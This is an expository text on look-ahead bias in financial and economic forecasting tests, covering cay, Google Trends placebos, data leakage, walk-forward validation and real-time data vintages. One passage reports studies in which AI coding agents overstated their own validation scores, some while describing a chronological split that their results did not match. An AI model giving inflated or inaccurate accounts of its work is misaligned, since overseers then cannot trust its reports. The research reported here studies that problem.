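For annual forecasts, hindsight in the weights added about 21 percentage points to the score and made a failed indicator look excellent. The test that kept this hindsight gave a score close to the ordinary in-sample score of 15.72 percent. Much of that success came from the stock market crash and recovery during the oil shock of 1973 to 1975.

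With the weights known at the time, cay performed much like most of the other indicators that Welch and Goyal tested. Several variables scored worse than cay in their results, including the variance of share returns at −27.14 percent, which contradicts their statement that cay had the worst score of any single variable.

The score may also be negative because early forecasters had too little data to estimate the weights. With annual data, the first regression has 13 coefficients, because it includes changes in assets and income for two years on either side. A forecaster at the start of 1965 could estimate them from at most 16 usable years. As the earlier formulas for least squares show, forecasts from such a fit can be very poor even if the relationship is real. But if scarce data were the whole explanation, the gap between the two versions should have narrowed as data accumulated, and over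 the last 30 years it was still about 20 points. An investor would therefore not have profited from waiting for a few more decades of data, although the relationship could still be real.

The five-year forecasts are more favourable to cay. Hindsight accounts for about two thirds of the score, but the remaining 9.10 percent is still better than the historical average. Welch and Goyal call the result "perhaps" promising but decline to endorse it. The five-year periods they forecast overlap, and only eight non-overlapping periods fit into the 41 years from 1965 to 2005.

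### Revised data as a second source of hindsight

Both versions of cay in this comparison used consumption and income figures that included the statistics office's later revisions. Guo (2008), in *Data Revisions and Out-of-Sample Stock Return Predictability*, separated the effect of these revisions from the effect of the weights. Guo collected the figures as they stood in each quarter from 1968 to 2002 and re-estimated the weights every quarter, once with the figures available at the time and once with the revised figures of 2002, so any difference between the two sets of forecasts must come from the revisions.

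Guo also added a second indicator, the recent variance of share prices. Guo reasoned that cay and variance both tend to be high before high returns but move in opposite directions, so a regression with only one of them understates its effect. The table shows whether each version forecast returns better than a constant.

| Weights | Consumption and income figures | cay alone | cay with variance |
|---|---|---|---|
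| From the full sample | Revised | Yes | Yes |
| Re-estimated each quarter | Revised | No | Yes |
| Re-estimated each quarter | As available at the time | No | No |

Adding variance as a predictor restores the forecasting power that cay loses when the weights are re-estimated, but only with revised data. Guo therefore attributes the real-time failure mainly to data revisions rather than to look-ahead bias in the weights. Under the definition used here, using revised data is also look-ahead bias.

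A single accounting change can alter an indicator's signal. In 1999, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis reclassified employers' contributions to the pension plans of government workers, which lowered measured labour income for 1996 and 1997. In the figures available in those years, cay was well below its average, a signal to sell shares, but in the 2002 figures for the same years it was near or above its average. An investor who followed the original signal would have missed a large rise in share prices.

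Revisions to labour income were generally large. From 1996 onwards, the correlation between its first published growth rates and the latest ones was only 0.50. For household net worth, the correlation was close to 1 because net worth moves mainly with share prices.

Guo's conclusion holds for the combination of cay and variance. Cay alone fails even with the revised data, as the middle row of the table shows. Welch and Goyal found the same in their annual test, where removing only the hindsight in the weights was enough to push the score below zero. Guo had theoretical reasons for adding variance, but made the choice after the returns were known.

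Guo also argues that cay's failure in real time supports the theory behind it. Revised figures contain less measurement error, so a genuine indicator should work better with them. Guo reports that cay predicts better than tay once the regression includes variance and a measure of recent changes in interest rates. On this view, investors could have corrected the pension figures themselves in 1996, because the bureau added no new information when it reclassified them. That is possible in principle, but they would have had to know which of many possible corrections to make. Guo advises practitioners to be cautious with cay in real time, and says only new data can settle whether its success reflects data mining.

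### Trading on Google searches

The cay experiments used one placebo indicator, but a dispute over internet searches involved 400, enough to show how high a useless indicator can score by luck.

*Quantifying Trading Behavior in Financial Markets Using Google Trends* (Preis, Moat and Stanley, 2013) tested a trading rule on 98 search terms. Google Trends publishes how often people search for a term each week. The rule compares searches in the latest week with the average of the preceding few weeks. If searches have risen, the trader bets that the Dow Jones share index will fall over the following week, and if they have fallen, that it will rise. Trading on the best term, "debt", from 2004 to early 2011 would have earned 326 percent before costs, compared with 16 percent for holding the index.

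Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed (2013) pointed out in *Predicting financial markets with Google Trends and not so random keywords* that the second-best term was "color". Its t-statistic was 2.2, against 2.3 for "debt", but the press coverage discussed only "debt". The t-statistic is the average weekly profit divided by its standard error, so for a useless term it behaves like the z-scores in the earlier examples. The best of 98 independent useless terms would be expected to score about 2.5, which is higher than the score for "debt".

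Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed then applied almost the same rule to searches for 200 illnesses, 100 classic cars and 100 arcade games, all of which people knew before 2004. They traded a fund that tracks the S&P 500, held it from Monday's close to Friday's, and compared each week's searches with a ten-week average. They tested the original list of financial terms in the same way.

| Terms | Highest t-statistics | Lowest t-statistics |
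|---|---|---|
| Illnesses | bone cancer 2.4, gout 2.2, alopecia 2.2 | multiple sclerosis −2.1, muscle cramps −1.9, premenstrual syndrome −1.8 |
| Classic cars | Shelby GT 500 2.4, Alfa Romeo Spider 1.7, Iso Grifo 1.7 | Chevrolet Impala −1.9, Triumph 2000 −1.9, Jaguar E-type −1.7 |
| Arcade games | Moon Patrol 2.7, Crystal Castles 2.4, Street Fighter 2.3 | Moon Buggy −2.1, Bubbles −2.0, Rampage −1.7 |
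| Original financial list | investment 2.0, Nasdaq 2.0, bonds 1.9 | labor −1.5, housing −1.2, success −1.2 |

The best placebo in each group outscored every financial term. At least five of the 400 placebos scored 2.3 or more, the original score of "debt". Chance alone would produce four or five. "Debt" was no longer among the top three financial terms after these small changes to the rule.

The placebos also show that a lucky result can hold up when the settings change, though researchers often cite this as evidence that a result is genuine. Neighbouring settings produce nearly the same trades, so a result that is lucky at one setting will usually be lucky at the next. When Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed varied the length of the average from 2 to 30 weeks, the t-statistic of "debt" was mostly between 1 and 2. That of "Moon Patrol" was higher and held up over a wider range of lengths.

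The financial terms do differ from the placebos in that their scores lean towards positive values. Their lowest score was −1.5, while each placebo group had at least one score of −1.9 or lower. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed think this may reflect weak but real information, since other researchers had also found that prices tend to reverse after a surge in searches. However, people tend to search for related financial terms at the same time, so many of the scores can lean in the same direction by chance.

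The lean could also come from hindsight in the list itself. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed object that the financial terms came from issues of the *Financial Times* published between 2004 and 2011, so words from 2011 helped to "predict" prices in 2004. By 2011, it was widely known that debt had been at the centre of a financial crisis. In a follow-up, *Do Google Trend data contain more predictability than price returns?* (2014), they identified another source of hindsight, a Google service that suggested words related to a given word. When they entered "finance", the suggestions included "debt", but in 2014 there was no way to find out what the service would have suggested in 2004.

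The follow-up also removed the choice of a single best term and setting by averaging the rule over all the terms in each list and every averaging length from 1 to 100 weeks. For the financial list, the Sharpe ratio after trading costs was 0.12, with a t-statistic of 0.37. The profit was flat from 2011 onwards, after the period the original test covered.

Even so, Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed end their 2013 paper by agreeing with Preis and colleagues that search data can help to predict prices. They used a more sophisticated backtesting system, which learns from past data how to combine searches and returns, and found no significant predictive information in any of the four lists. When they applied the system to what they call suitable keywords and suitable assets, the strategy made a consistent profit. They describe this result as preliminary and refer readers to an investment company's internal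 report for details. The result is hard to weigh without a count of the keywords and assets they tried.

The follow-up is more informative because it compares search data with past returns, a better benchmark than zero. The same system forecast the returns of large American companies from search data alone, from past returns alone, and from both. The keywords were mostly company names and stock symbols.

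| Data used | Average weekly return after costs | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 0.183% | 2.93 |
| Past returns | 0.169% | 2.72 |
| Both | 0.171% | 2.73 |

Each version made a profit, and the differences between them were negligible. If the paper had reported only the first row, readers might have credited the search data with a result that past prices could produce just as well. The backtest itself involves some hindsight, as Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed acknowledge. It uses computing methods that were not available for most of the period, and Google did not update the search data reliably before August 2008.

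### Choosing predictors before cross-validation

People chose the financial search terms. When a program chooses predictors from thousands of candidates, the same kind of hindsight can produce near-perfect scores from pure noise. This can happen even if the researcher tests the final model by cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn and scores a model fitted to the rest.

*The Elements of Statistical Learning* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, 2009) gives the standard example. There are 50 cases, split evenly between two classes, and 5,000 predictors that are unrelated to the classes. The analyst picks the 100 predictors that correlate most strongly with the classes across all 50 cases, then cross-validates a rule that gives each held-out case the class of the most similar remaining case. In 50 simulations, the average cross-validated error was 3 percent. The true error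 is 50 percent, the same as random guessing, because the predictors contain no information about the classes.

With only 50 cases, about 100 of the 5,000 useless predictors will have a correlation with the class stronger than 0.33, in one direction or the other, by chance. The analyst keeps those 100. When the analyst later holds out cases, the model is fitted without their classes, but those classes helped to select the predictors, so the predictors correlate with them too.

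The remedy is to repeat the selection in every round of cross-validation, using only the cases that are not held out. The held-out case then has no influence on the list, and the average error returns to about 50 percent. A simulated out-of-sample test needs the same remedy, with a new search at each date.

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) surveys reports of leakage that affected 294 papers in 17 fields. It classifies leakage into eight types, one of which is selecting predictors using the training and test data together.

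Kapoor and Narayanan also examined in detail 12 papers that predicted civil war, tested the predictions on separate data and shared their complete code and data. Four of these papers claimed that complex machine-learning models clearly outperformed logistic regression, a simple method that political scientists had used for decades. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in all four and in none of the other eight.

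In three of the four papers, the problem came from filling in missing values using the training and test data together, which can reveal the outcome. In an invented example, a country's oil exports are missing for a year in the test data, and the program fills the gap with the average of similar cases, where "similar" takes into account whether a war broke out. Years with a war might then receive values near 12.3 and years without one values near 11.8. A complex model can learn such narrow bands, while logistic regression assumes that risk rises or falls steadily with exports and gains much less from them, so the leak makes the complex model look superior. The fourth paper used predictors that were close substitutes for the outcome.

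Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors and ran the comparisons again. In three of the four papers, the complex models no longer did better than logistic regression. In the fourth, their lead shrank from 0.14 to 0.015, where a score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is strong evidence about those four papers, because the reanalysis used the original data and changed only the faulty steps. Complex models might still forecast wars better in other studies, and 12 papers with public code may not be typical of the field.

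### What a placebo can and cannot show

A placebo tests the whole procedure only if it goes through every step. In the example with 5,000 useless predictors, an analyst might shuffle the classes at random and repeat the test, expecting an error of 50 percent. If the analyst shuffles them before selecting the predictors, the error will again be about 3 percent, which exposes the fault. But if the analyst keeps the 100 predictors already selected and then shuffles the classes, the error will be about 50 percent, and the original 3 percent will wrongly look like a real discovery.

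Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed recommend a similar check for programming errors, which is to replace the prices with random series and then do the same with the search data. If the backtest still tends to make money, the program has a bug. This check would detect a program that uses next week's price by mistake, but not hindsight in the choice of the keyword "debt", because random prices have no 2008 crisis for the keyword to match.

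The placebo terms for illnesses, cars and games have the same limitation. People knew all of them before 2004, so they are free of the hindsight that may have affected the financial list. They show how well terms can perform by luck under this trading rule. If the financial terms had clearly beaten them, the reason could still have been hindsight in the list rather than information in the searches. A better placebo for separating these two explanations would be a set of terms from a subject unrelated to finance, chosen in 2011 with knowledge of the years since 2004.

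A placebo should also behave like the indicator over time. Slow-moving series can appear related when they are not, because each has only a few long swings that may happen to line up. Ferson, Sarkissian and Simin (2003), in *Is Stock Return Predictability Spurious?*, warn that this problem and data mining reinforce each other in forecasts of share returns. A search through many series for the best fit tends to turn up slow-moving ones whose swings match by accident. Random numbers drawn afresh each quarter would therefore be too easy for an indicator such as cay to beat, and calendar time is a much harder test because it rises steadily.

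Novy-Marx (2012), in *Pseudo-Predictability in Conditional Asset Pricing Tests*, used the weather, global warming, sunspots and the positions of the planets to "explain" the performance of well-known trading strategies. Many of the relationships were significant in the usual regressions. One could invent a story for some of them, for example that weather affects traders' moods, but the results for sunspots and planets make it more likely that the usual significance tests are too lenient for slow-moving series.

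If a placebo does as well as an indicator, the indicator's score is no longer evidence that it works, but the indicator could still be useful. A true relationship can be too weak for the test to separate from luck, which might be why the financial search terms leaned only slightly positive. A placebo's score also doesn't measure how much of the indicator's score came from look-ahead bias, since luck and slow-moving data can raise both. Welch and Goyal could measure the effect of hindsight in cay's weights, 21 points, because they removed that hindsight and changed nothing else in the test.

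## Historical tests that confine each forecast to the past

Welch and Goyal removed the hindsight from cay by re-estimating its weights each year from the data up to that year. A tester can run this kind of simulated out-of-sample test on any indicator. Such tests differ in how much past data goes into each fit, how the tester chooses the settings, and how the tester handles cases whose outcomes span both the learning and test periods. Mishandling those cases can nearly triple a model's apparent score.

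### Holdouts and moving windows

Suppose an analyst has monthly data from January 1990 onwards and wants to forecast how much industrial output will grow over the next 12 months.

A single holdout splits the record once. For example, the analyst fits the rule at the end of 2004, freezes it and scores its forecasts for later years. This design is easy to audit because there is only one date to check for leaks. But by 2019 the forecasts depend on a 15-year-old fit, which a real forecaster would have updated.

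With an expanding window, the analyst refits the rule every month on all data since January 1990. With a rolling window, each refit uses a fixed stretch of recent data, such as the last ten years. The expanding window is better if the relationship is stable, because more data makes the coefficient estimates less noisy. The rolling window adapts if the relationship changes, but slowly. Five years after a change, half the data in a ten-year window still predates it.

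### Which rows to drop at one refit

Each row of the analyst's data pairs one month's indicator reading with output growth over the following 12 months. At the end of December 2009, with that month's figures already published, the analyst refits the rule to forecast growth over 2010.

| Month of the reading | Rows | Outcome period ends | Use at this refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1990 to December 2008 | 228 | by December 2009 | learn from them |
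| January to November 2009 | 11 | January to November 2010 | drop them |
| December 2009 | 1 | December 2010 | forecast its outcome |

The outcome for the January 2009 row depends on the output figure for January 2010, so the analyst has to leave that row out even though its indicator reading is almost a year old. A program that takes every row before December 2009 will include eleven rows whose outcomes lie partly in the future. The November 2009 row is the worst, because it shares 11 of its 12 outcome months with the forecast.

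One month later, the row for January 2009 becomes usable, while the rows for February to December 2009 remain excluded. The gap moves forward with each refit and always contains eleven rows. If the statistics office publishes output figures a month late, the gap grows by one row, and the December 2008 row must also be excluded.

The 228 usable rows also contain less information than 228 independent rows would, because neighbouring rows share 11 months of their outcomes. Only 19 outcomes fit in the whole learning period without overlapping.

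### Tuning without the test period

The analyst also has to choose settings, such as the length of the window or the number of variables. Choosing them by their scores in the test period would break the information rule. Walk-forward tuning avoids this with a validation period nested inside the learning data. At the end of December 2009, the steps could be:

1. Set aside the rows from January 2006 to December 2008 for validation.
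2. Fit the rule under each candidate setting to the rows from January 1990 to January 2005, whose outcomes a forecaster knew by the end of January 2006.
3. Score each version on the validation rows and keep the best setting.
4. Refit the rule with that setting on all 228 rows and issue one forecast for 2010.

The second step omits the rows for February to December 2005 for the same reason that the main refit drops eleven rows from 2009. The winner's validation score is inflated because it is the best of several, but this doesn't matter if the analyst reports only the score of the final forecasts.

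Three years is a short period for choosing settings, and blocked cross-validation makes fuller use of the learning data. The analyst cuts the data into, say, five continuous blocks, holds out each block in turn and fits the rule on the other four. Some of these fits use later years to forecast earlier ones. That is fine for choosing settings in December 2009, when all five blocks are in the past, but the scores don't measure how well the rule would have forecast in those years.

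A held-out block usually has learning data on both sides. If it contains the readings for 2000 to 2003, their outcomes run from February 2000 to December 2004. Purging drops every learning row whose outcome overlaps that period, in this case the readings for February to December 1999 and for January to November 2004. An embargo drops perhaps three more months of readings after the block, because slow-moving readings from early 2005 still reflect what happened in 2004. Marcos López de Prado introduced this combination for financial data. Some researchers use "embargo" more loosely, for any gap between learning and test data.

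In one extension, the analyst cuts the record into six blocks and holds out each possible pair in turn. This gives 15 splits, whose results combine into five complete backtests. The spread between the five shows how much the result depends on the split, but all five cover the same history.

### Scaling, filtering and variable choice

Dropping the right rows doesn't help if later data have already affected the readings. At every refit, the analyst has to redo each step that learns from the data.

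To scale the readings, the analyst recomputes their mean and spread each month. At the December 2009 refit, the analyst may use readings up to that month, including those in the eleven dropped rows, because those readings were already public even though their outcomes were not. The analyst does not revise forecasts recorded at earlier refits.

Filters are more dangerous because they can create what looks like an early warning. A common way to smooth a monthly series is to replace each value with the average of 13 months, from six months before to six months after. Suppose an indicator stays at 5 until February 2010, then jumps to 18 in March and stays there. The smoothed series starts to rise in September 2009, when it reaches 6, and it reaches 9 by December. If an analyst smooths the whole file before splitting it, the indicator will appear to rise six months before the jump. A forecaster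 in December 2009 could only have averaged the months up to then, and would have seen 5.

The choice of variables must also rely only on past data. One method that Welch and Goyal tested considers every combination of their variables each year and picks the one with the smallest forecasting errors up to then, so the search is part of the test. If an analyst instead searches the full record once and then refits only the coefficients, the forecasts contain the kind of hindsight that produced near-perfect scores from 5,000 useless predictors.

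Even the scoring formula can use later data. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (2026) reports that 30-minute forecasts from Kronos-small, a pretrained forecasting model, had an average rank correlation of 0.188 with the outcomes within each day. The correlation compares each value with the day's mean, which includes prices from after the earlier forecasts were made. In a random walk, a price above the day's mean tends to come before a fall, so the formula gives a higher score to any model that bets on reversals. When the researchers compared the score with scores from real price moves whose directions they had randomized, they could not rule out chance at the 5 percent level.

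### Random and chronological splits compared

Many analysts validate a model on randomly chosen dates instead of later ones. Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026), who work at Everesteer, a company that runs a forecasting platform, measured the effect of this choice in *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*. They tested AI agents that write and run their own forecasting code. The agents received daily data on futures contracts, with names and dates hidden, and had to rank the contracts by their volatility-adjusted return over the next 20 trading days. The score was the rank correlation between the predicted and actual order, averaged over four later test periods of about a year each.

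Most of the prompts let the agents decide how to validate their models. The researchers compared each agent's reported validation score with its score in the test periods. Of the 28 runs that held out random days, 26 reported a score more than 0.2 too high, although the agents' typical test score was only about 0.11. Among the 115 runs that validated on later days, the median reported score was 0.009 too low.

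The random split fails because the days around each held-out day are in the training data. The 20-day returns from two neighbouring days share 19 days, and the indicators are nearly identical. A flexible model can therefore predict roughly the neighbour's return for the held-out day, but it can't do this for a day next year because the returns of the surrounding days aren't yet known.

The agents chose their own validation method, so this was not a controlled experiment. The choice also differed between models. On seven of the prompts, Claude Sonnet 5.5 held out random days in 18 of 35 runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 never did. But the gap is between two scores for the same forecasting model, so a weak forecasting model would not by itself produce it. In three other runs, agents described a chronological split but also overstated their scores, and Bencsik and colleagues could not explain why from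 the agents' descriptions.

A December 2026 EconoTimes report, *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show*, gives the same figures but adds that requiring a gap between groups of days reduced the error further. The original paper doesn't show this. With the required gap, no run overstated its score by more than 0.049, while among 59 runs that tuned and validated on later days, leaving aside the unexplained ones, the largest overstatement was 0.037.

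A gap adds little to a single chronological split because only the first few weeks of a long validation period overlap with the learning data. A gap matters much more with monthly refits, since every forecast comes right after the learning data. Bencsik and colleagues left a gap in their final test by withholding the 41 days after the learning data. Each outcome takes 21 trading days to complete.

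Testing a program on new cases from the same period it was tuned on can also overstate its improvement, even if none of those cases were used for tuning. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), AI coding agents tuned a prediction program on data from 2006. The program improved clearly on other data from 2006, but only a third of that gain remained on data from 2007. The original program scored 0.7148 on 2006 and 0.7175 on 2007, so the later year was not harder in general. The researchers did not test why the gain shrank, but the agents may have adapted the program to conditions specific to 2006.

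### Forecasting the equity premium

The best-known use of an expanding window is in Welch and Goyal's study of the equity premium, which is the return on shares minus the short-term interest rate. They tested cay and 16 other indicators that economists had proposed, using data from as early as 1872 through 2005. Each year they used all the data so far to re-estimate the link between an indicator and the next year's premium. They compared the resulting forecast with the average premium up to that date, using the same out-of-sample R² as for cay.

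The study's forecasts start either 20 years after an indicator's data begin or in 1965. The table shows six of the indicators and two methods that combine several. Scores are in percent, and a dash means the study gives no figure.

| Predictor of next year's premium | In-sample | Out-of-sample, after 20 years of data | Out-of-sample, from 1965 | Out-of-sample, last 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
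| Dividends relative to share prices | 0.49 | −2.06 | −3.69 | −15.14 |
| Earnings relative to share prices | 1.08 | −1.78 | −1.10 | −5.98 |
| Companies' book value relative to market value | 3.20 | −1.72 | −12.71 | −29.31 |
| Investment relative to capital | 6.63 | −1.77 | −1.77 | −18.02 |
| Net issues of new shares | 8.15 | −5.07 | −6.79 | −8.63 |
| Shares as a proportion of all new financing | 9.15 | 2.04 | −1.00 | −15.33 |
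| All variables in one regression | 13.81 | −139.03 | −176.18 | – |
| Best combination so far, chosen again each year | – | −22.50 | −23.71 | −43.40 |

Only one of the 16 indicators beat the historical average when forecasts began after 20 years of data, and none did when they began in 1965. The regression with every variable had the highest in-sample score in the table and by far the worst out-of-sample scores, as expected with many coefficients and few observations. Choosing the best combination again each year used only past data, but it did not beat the historical average either.

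Much of the apparent success of these indicators came from the oil shock of 1973 to 1975, when American share prices fell by about 40 percent and then partly recovered. Welch and Goyal give some weight to successful forecasts of a large crash, but they don't treat consecutive years in one unusual episode as independent evidence. No indicator did well in the 30 years after the oil shock.

In five-year forecasts, investment relative to capital had an encouraging out-of-sample score of 12.99 percent, mainly because it predicted the fall in share prices after 2000. In 1997 it implied a premium of −1 percent for the next five years, while the historical average implied 31 percent and the actual figure was −23 percent. Welch and Goyal declined to endorse either this result or cay's five-year result.

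### Does failing the test mean there is no relationship?

Economists disagree about what such failures mean. Inoue and Kilian (2002), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, argue that they often occur because the out-of-sample test is weak. An in-sample R² is inflated, but a significance test on the same data accounts for the number of fitted coefficients. If there is no relationship, a properly calculated in-sample test at the 5 percent level gives a false positive about 5 percent of the time, and an out-of-sample test does no better. The two tests therefore differ in power, the chance of detecting a relationship that exists.

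Splitting the data reduces statistical power. Suppose a real relationship produces an average t-statistic of 2.5 over the full record. A test for an effect in the expected direction at the 5 percent level will detect it 80 percent of the time. On half the record, the average t-statistic is 1.8 and the chance of detection is 55 percent.

A forecasting test is even harder to pass, because the indicator must improve forecasts enough to offset the errors in its estimated coefficients. Under the earlier least-squares formulas, an indicator that truly explains 2 percent of the variation in annual returns needs about 50 years of estimation data before its forecasts can be expected to beat the average of past returns. A real but weak relationship can therefore produce a negative out-of-sample R².

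Inoue and Kilian compared the power of the tests in simulations, reserving 30 to 70 percent of the data for learning. An in-sample test for an effect in the expected direction had more power than every out-of-sample test at each strength of relationship they tried. It still had more power when they added a second, useless indicator and corrected for the choice between the two. An in-sample test that allowed for effects in either direction sometimes had less power than out-of-sample tests that refit the model at each date.

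In the version published in 2005, Inoue and Kilian conclude that neither data mining nor unmodelled structural change plausibly explains why in-sample tests find predictability more often than out-of-sample tests do. They argue that a relationship that exists for only part of the record can be easier to detect in-sample, because an out-of-sample test may miss it, depending on when the relationship changes.

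Diebold objects to splitting the data partly because researchers misuse his own test. He and Roberto Mariano designed it to compare the accuracy of two sets of forecasts, but many researchers now apply it to simulated forecasts to choose between models. In a published comment, Hansen and Timmermann (2015) note that the test would have been much less successful if it applied only to judgmental forecasts, such as those in surveys, because such data are scarce.

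Welch and Goyal accept that an in-sample test has more power if the model is correct and stable, but they use out-of-sample performance to check whether it is stable. They argue that critics have calculated the wrong kind of power. Nobody would propose an indicator that fails in-sample, so the relevant power is the chance that a real indicator passes the out-of-sample test after passing the in-sample one. For the four indicators in the table with significant in-sample results, this chance was 61 to 77 percent in simulations with forecasts beginning in 1965 or soon after. None of the four passed. Their failures are not independent, since all four indicators forecast the same returns, but it would still be surprising if all four relationships were real and stable.

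They also reply that the indicators did better early on and worse later. If the forecasts had failed because early forecasters had too little data, they should have improved as data accumulated. Even the regressions with full hindsight fitted the last 30 years badly, with in-sample scores between −5 and −12 percent for these four indicators.

The timing is the better of the two replies, and low power alone can't easily explain it. But a real relationship can also disappear, for instance if investors learn to trade on it, so the timing doesn't show that the early relationships were spurious. Inoue and Kilian's case for in-sample tests is strongest when the question is whether a relationship ever existed. They accept out-of-sample tests of whether people could have used the predictability in real time. Their defence also assumes that the data are free of other hindsight. A significance test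 allows for the coefficients estimated in its own regression, but not for weights estimated separately from the full record, as with cay.

### Repeated use of the test period and White's reality check

Reporting only the best of several simulated out-of-sample tests inflates the score, as any search for the best result does. Inoue and Kilian point out that this happens even without a deliberate search if several researchers each try a different indicator and journals publish only the significant results.

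The econometrician Halbert White proposed a remedy in 2000, which he called a reality check. It asks how well the best of all the indicators would have done by luck, as the deflated Sharpe ratio does, but it gets the answer by resampling the test period:

1. For each indicator and each date, compute how much smaller its squared error was than that of a benchmark, such as the average so far. Average these gains over the test period and note the highest average.
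2. Build an artificial test period by drawing stretches of dates at random from the real one, using the same dates for every indicator.
3. Average each indicator's gains in the artificial period and subtract its average from the real period, so that no indicator has a true advantage. Note the highest result.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of artificial periods in which the highest result was at least as large as the real one.

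Suppose the best of twenty indicators has a z-score of 2.1. If it had been the only indicator tested, luck would produce such a score about 2 percent of the time. If the twenty are independent, the best of them will reach 2.1 by luck 30 percent of the time. If they are nearly copies of one another, the chance stays close to 2 percent. The reality check accounts for this because it uses the same dates for all the indicators, which preserves the correlations between them.

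However, the tester still needs the results of every indicator tried, including abandoned ones and those that other teams tested. Adding erratic, useless indicators also makes the test less likely to detect a good one. The third step treats even a terrible indicator as if it were as good as the benchmark, so its swings raise the level that the best indicator has to beat.

White's theory assumes that the test statistic is normally distributed in large samples. Inoue and Kilian note that this doesn't hold when one model contains the other, as in the common comparison between a regression on an indicator and a simple average. They worked out separate thresholds for both in-sample and out-of-sample tests in that case. Their method needs a limited list of linear models, because the number of possible nonlinear models is infinite.

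### The choice of split date

The tester also has to decide when the test period begins, and a different date can reverse the result. In Welch and Goyal's five-year forecasts, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates scored 10.46 percent if forecasts began in 1965, but −26.52 percent if they began 20 years after the data start. For annual forecasts, the variance of share prices scored −27.14 percent with the early start and −2.44 percent from 1965, because the early start included a disastrous stretch from 1930 to 1933. The end date can also change the result. Two teams disagreed about whether the proportion of new financing raised through shares predicts returns, and moving the final year slightly could change whether the result was significant.

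Welch and Goyal admit that any start date is arbitrary. Besides reporting results for several, they plot a running total of each indicator's gains in accuracy over the historical average. The line rises in years when the indicator forecast better than the average and falls when it forecast worse. Readers can compare the line's height at any two dates to see whether the indicator forecast better over that period. This makes it hard to hide a convenient choice of start date, although the plot still depends on the year in which the learning data begin.

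The tester also chooses the length of the learning window. In *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, Inoue and Rossi warn that repeating the usual test with several lengths is a form of data snooping, while using a single length may miss real predictive ability. Their tests evaluate the forecasts over a wide range of lengths together.

A short test period can mislead even if nobody chose it for its results. The AI agents in the Everesteer experiments could see their scores on a practice year, which happened to show the opposite pattern from the longer history. In the experiments without the platform, 96 percent of valid runs scored below zero in that year, yet 98 percent scored above zero in all four later periods. Across 361 models on the company's platform, practice scores had a correlation of −0.62 with average later scores. Some agents trusted the practice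 year enough to reverse their models' predictions before betting virtual money on them. Bencsik and colleagues counted 25 such bets, of which 24 lost.

### Designers who already know the test period

A designer's knowledge of past events can bias a test in the same way as a search through many indicators, even if the designer tries only one. Suppose an analyst in 2010 chooses mortgage lending as an indicator because of the 2008 crisis, then tests it with an expanding window from 1995 onwards. If twenty kinds of lending had seemed equally plausible in 1995, the analyst has in effect used knowledge of the crisis to pick the best of twenty. A reality check would not correct for this, because it accounts only for the indicators that were tried, and the analyst tried one.

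The same doubt can apply to a sensible economic restriction. John Campbell and Samuel Thompson argued in 2005 that a reasonable investor would never forecast a negative equity premium, so a test should replace such forecasts with zero. Welch and Goyal applied this restriction to monthly forecasts, together with a rule that ignores an indicator whenever its estimated effect has the wrong sign. Among the 11 indicators with significant in-sample results, the two restrictions raised the number that beat the historical average from one to four, although those four scored only 0.15 to 0.30 percent.

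The restriction replaced 54 percent of the forecasts based on dividend yield. Welch and Goyal explain that it can help because shares did very well in the 1980s and 1990s, when many of the indicators were pessimistic. An investor in 1950 could have justified the restriction without hindsight, by reasoning that people hold risky shares only if they expect a reward. But Campbell and Thompson proposed it when everyone knew that the pessimistic forecasts had been wrong, and a backtest on those decades cannot show whether anyone would have adopted it beforehand.

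## Repeating old forecasts with the data first published

A simulated out-of-sample test still contains hindsight if its data include later revisions. Such revisions alone determined whether cay, combined with share-price variance, could forecast returns. To remove this hindsight, a tester repeats the old forecasts using data vintages, the data available at the time of each forecast. When economists did this for the American index of leading economic indicators, most of its apparent forecasting gain disappeared.

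### Reading a table of vintages

A vintage table has a row for each period that the figures describe and a column for each date of publication. Croushore (2008), in *Frontiers of Real-Time Data Analysis*, gives these figures for American output after inflation, in billions of dollars:

| Quarter | Published November 1965 | Published February 1966 | Published May 1966 | Published February 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
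| 1947, second | 309.0 | 309.0 | 309.0 | 1,568.7 |
| 1947, third | 309.6 | 309.6 | 309.6 | 1,568.0 |
| 1965, third | 609.1 | 613.0 | 613.0 | 3,214.1 |
| 1965, fourth | – | 621.7 | 624.4 | 3,291.8 |
| 1966, first | – | – | 633.8 | 3,372.3 |

Each column is one vintage and reaches one quarter further than the last, so the blank cells form a triangle. Each row shows how the estimate for one quarter changed over time. The filled cells along the triangle's diagonal edge are the first releases.

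The level jumps between 1966 and 2008 only because the statisticians changed the base year for prices. The growth rates matter more. In the February 1966 column, output grew by 1.4 percent in the last quarter of 1965. That figure is 1.9 percent in the column published three months later and 2.4 percent in the 2008 column. Even the small rise in the third quarter of 1947 had become a small fall by 2008.

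To rerun old forecasts, the tester computes growth rates from the February 1966 column alone, fits the rule and issues a forecast. The tester then repeats all of these steps using only the May column, because the growth rates for 1965 have changed too. Comparing the first release for the fourth quarter of 1965 with the first release for the third gives growth of 2.1 percent, which no forecaster saw. Part of that growth is the upward revision to the third quarter.

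A single column still mixes figures of different quality. Clements and Galvão (2018) point out that its latest entries are first releases, while those from a decade earlier have usually been revised many times. A rule fitted to the column is therefore based mostly on heavily revised figures, but its forecast depends on newly released ones. Forecasters at the time had the same problem, so a rerun should keep it. Croushore reports that some economists reduce the problem by fitting their models along the diagonals, where every figure has been revised the same number of times.

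The tester must also decide which version of the outcome to score against. Using a late version can be unfair to the forecaster, even though it doesn't leak into the forecast. In 2008, for example, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis was considering counting research spending as investment from 2013, which would raise measured output. Croushore argues that nobody should expect forecasters to anticipate such changes, and recommends scoring against an early release or the last vintage before a redefinition. The tester may never get a final figure. The bureau first put growth in consumer spending for the second quarter of 1973 at 0.8 percent, then revised it to 0.4 percent a month later, −1.3 percent in 1982 and −0.2 percent in 2003.

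### The American leading index

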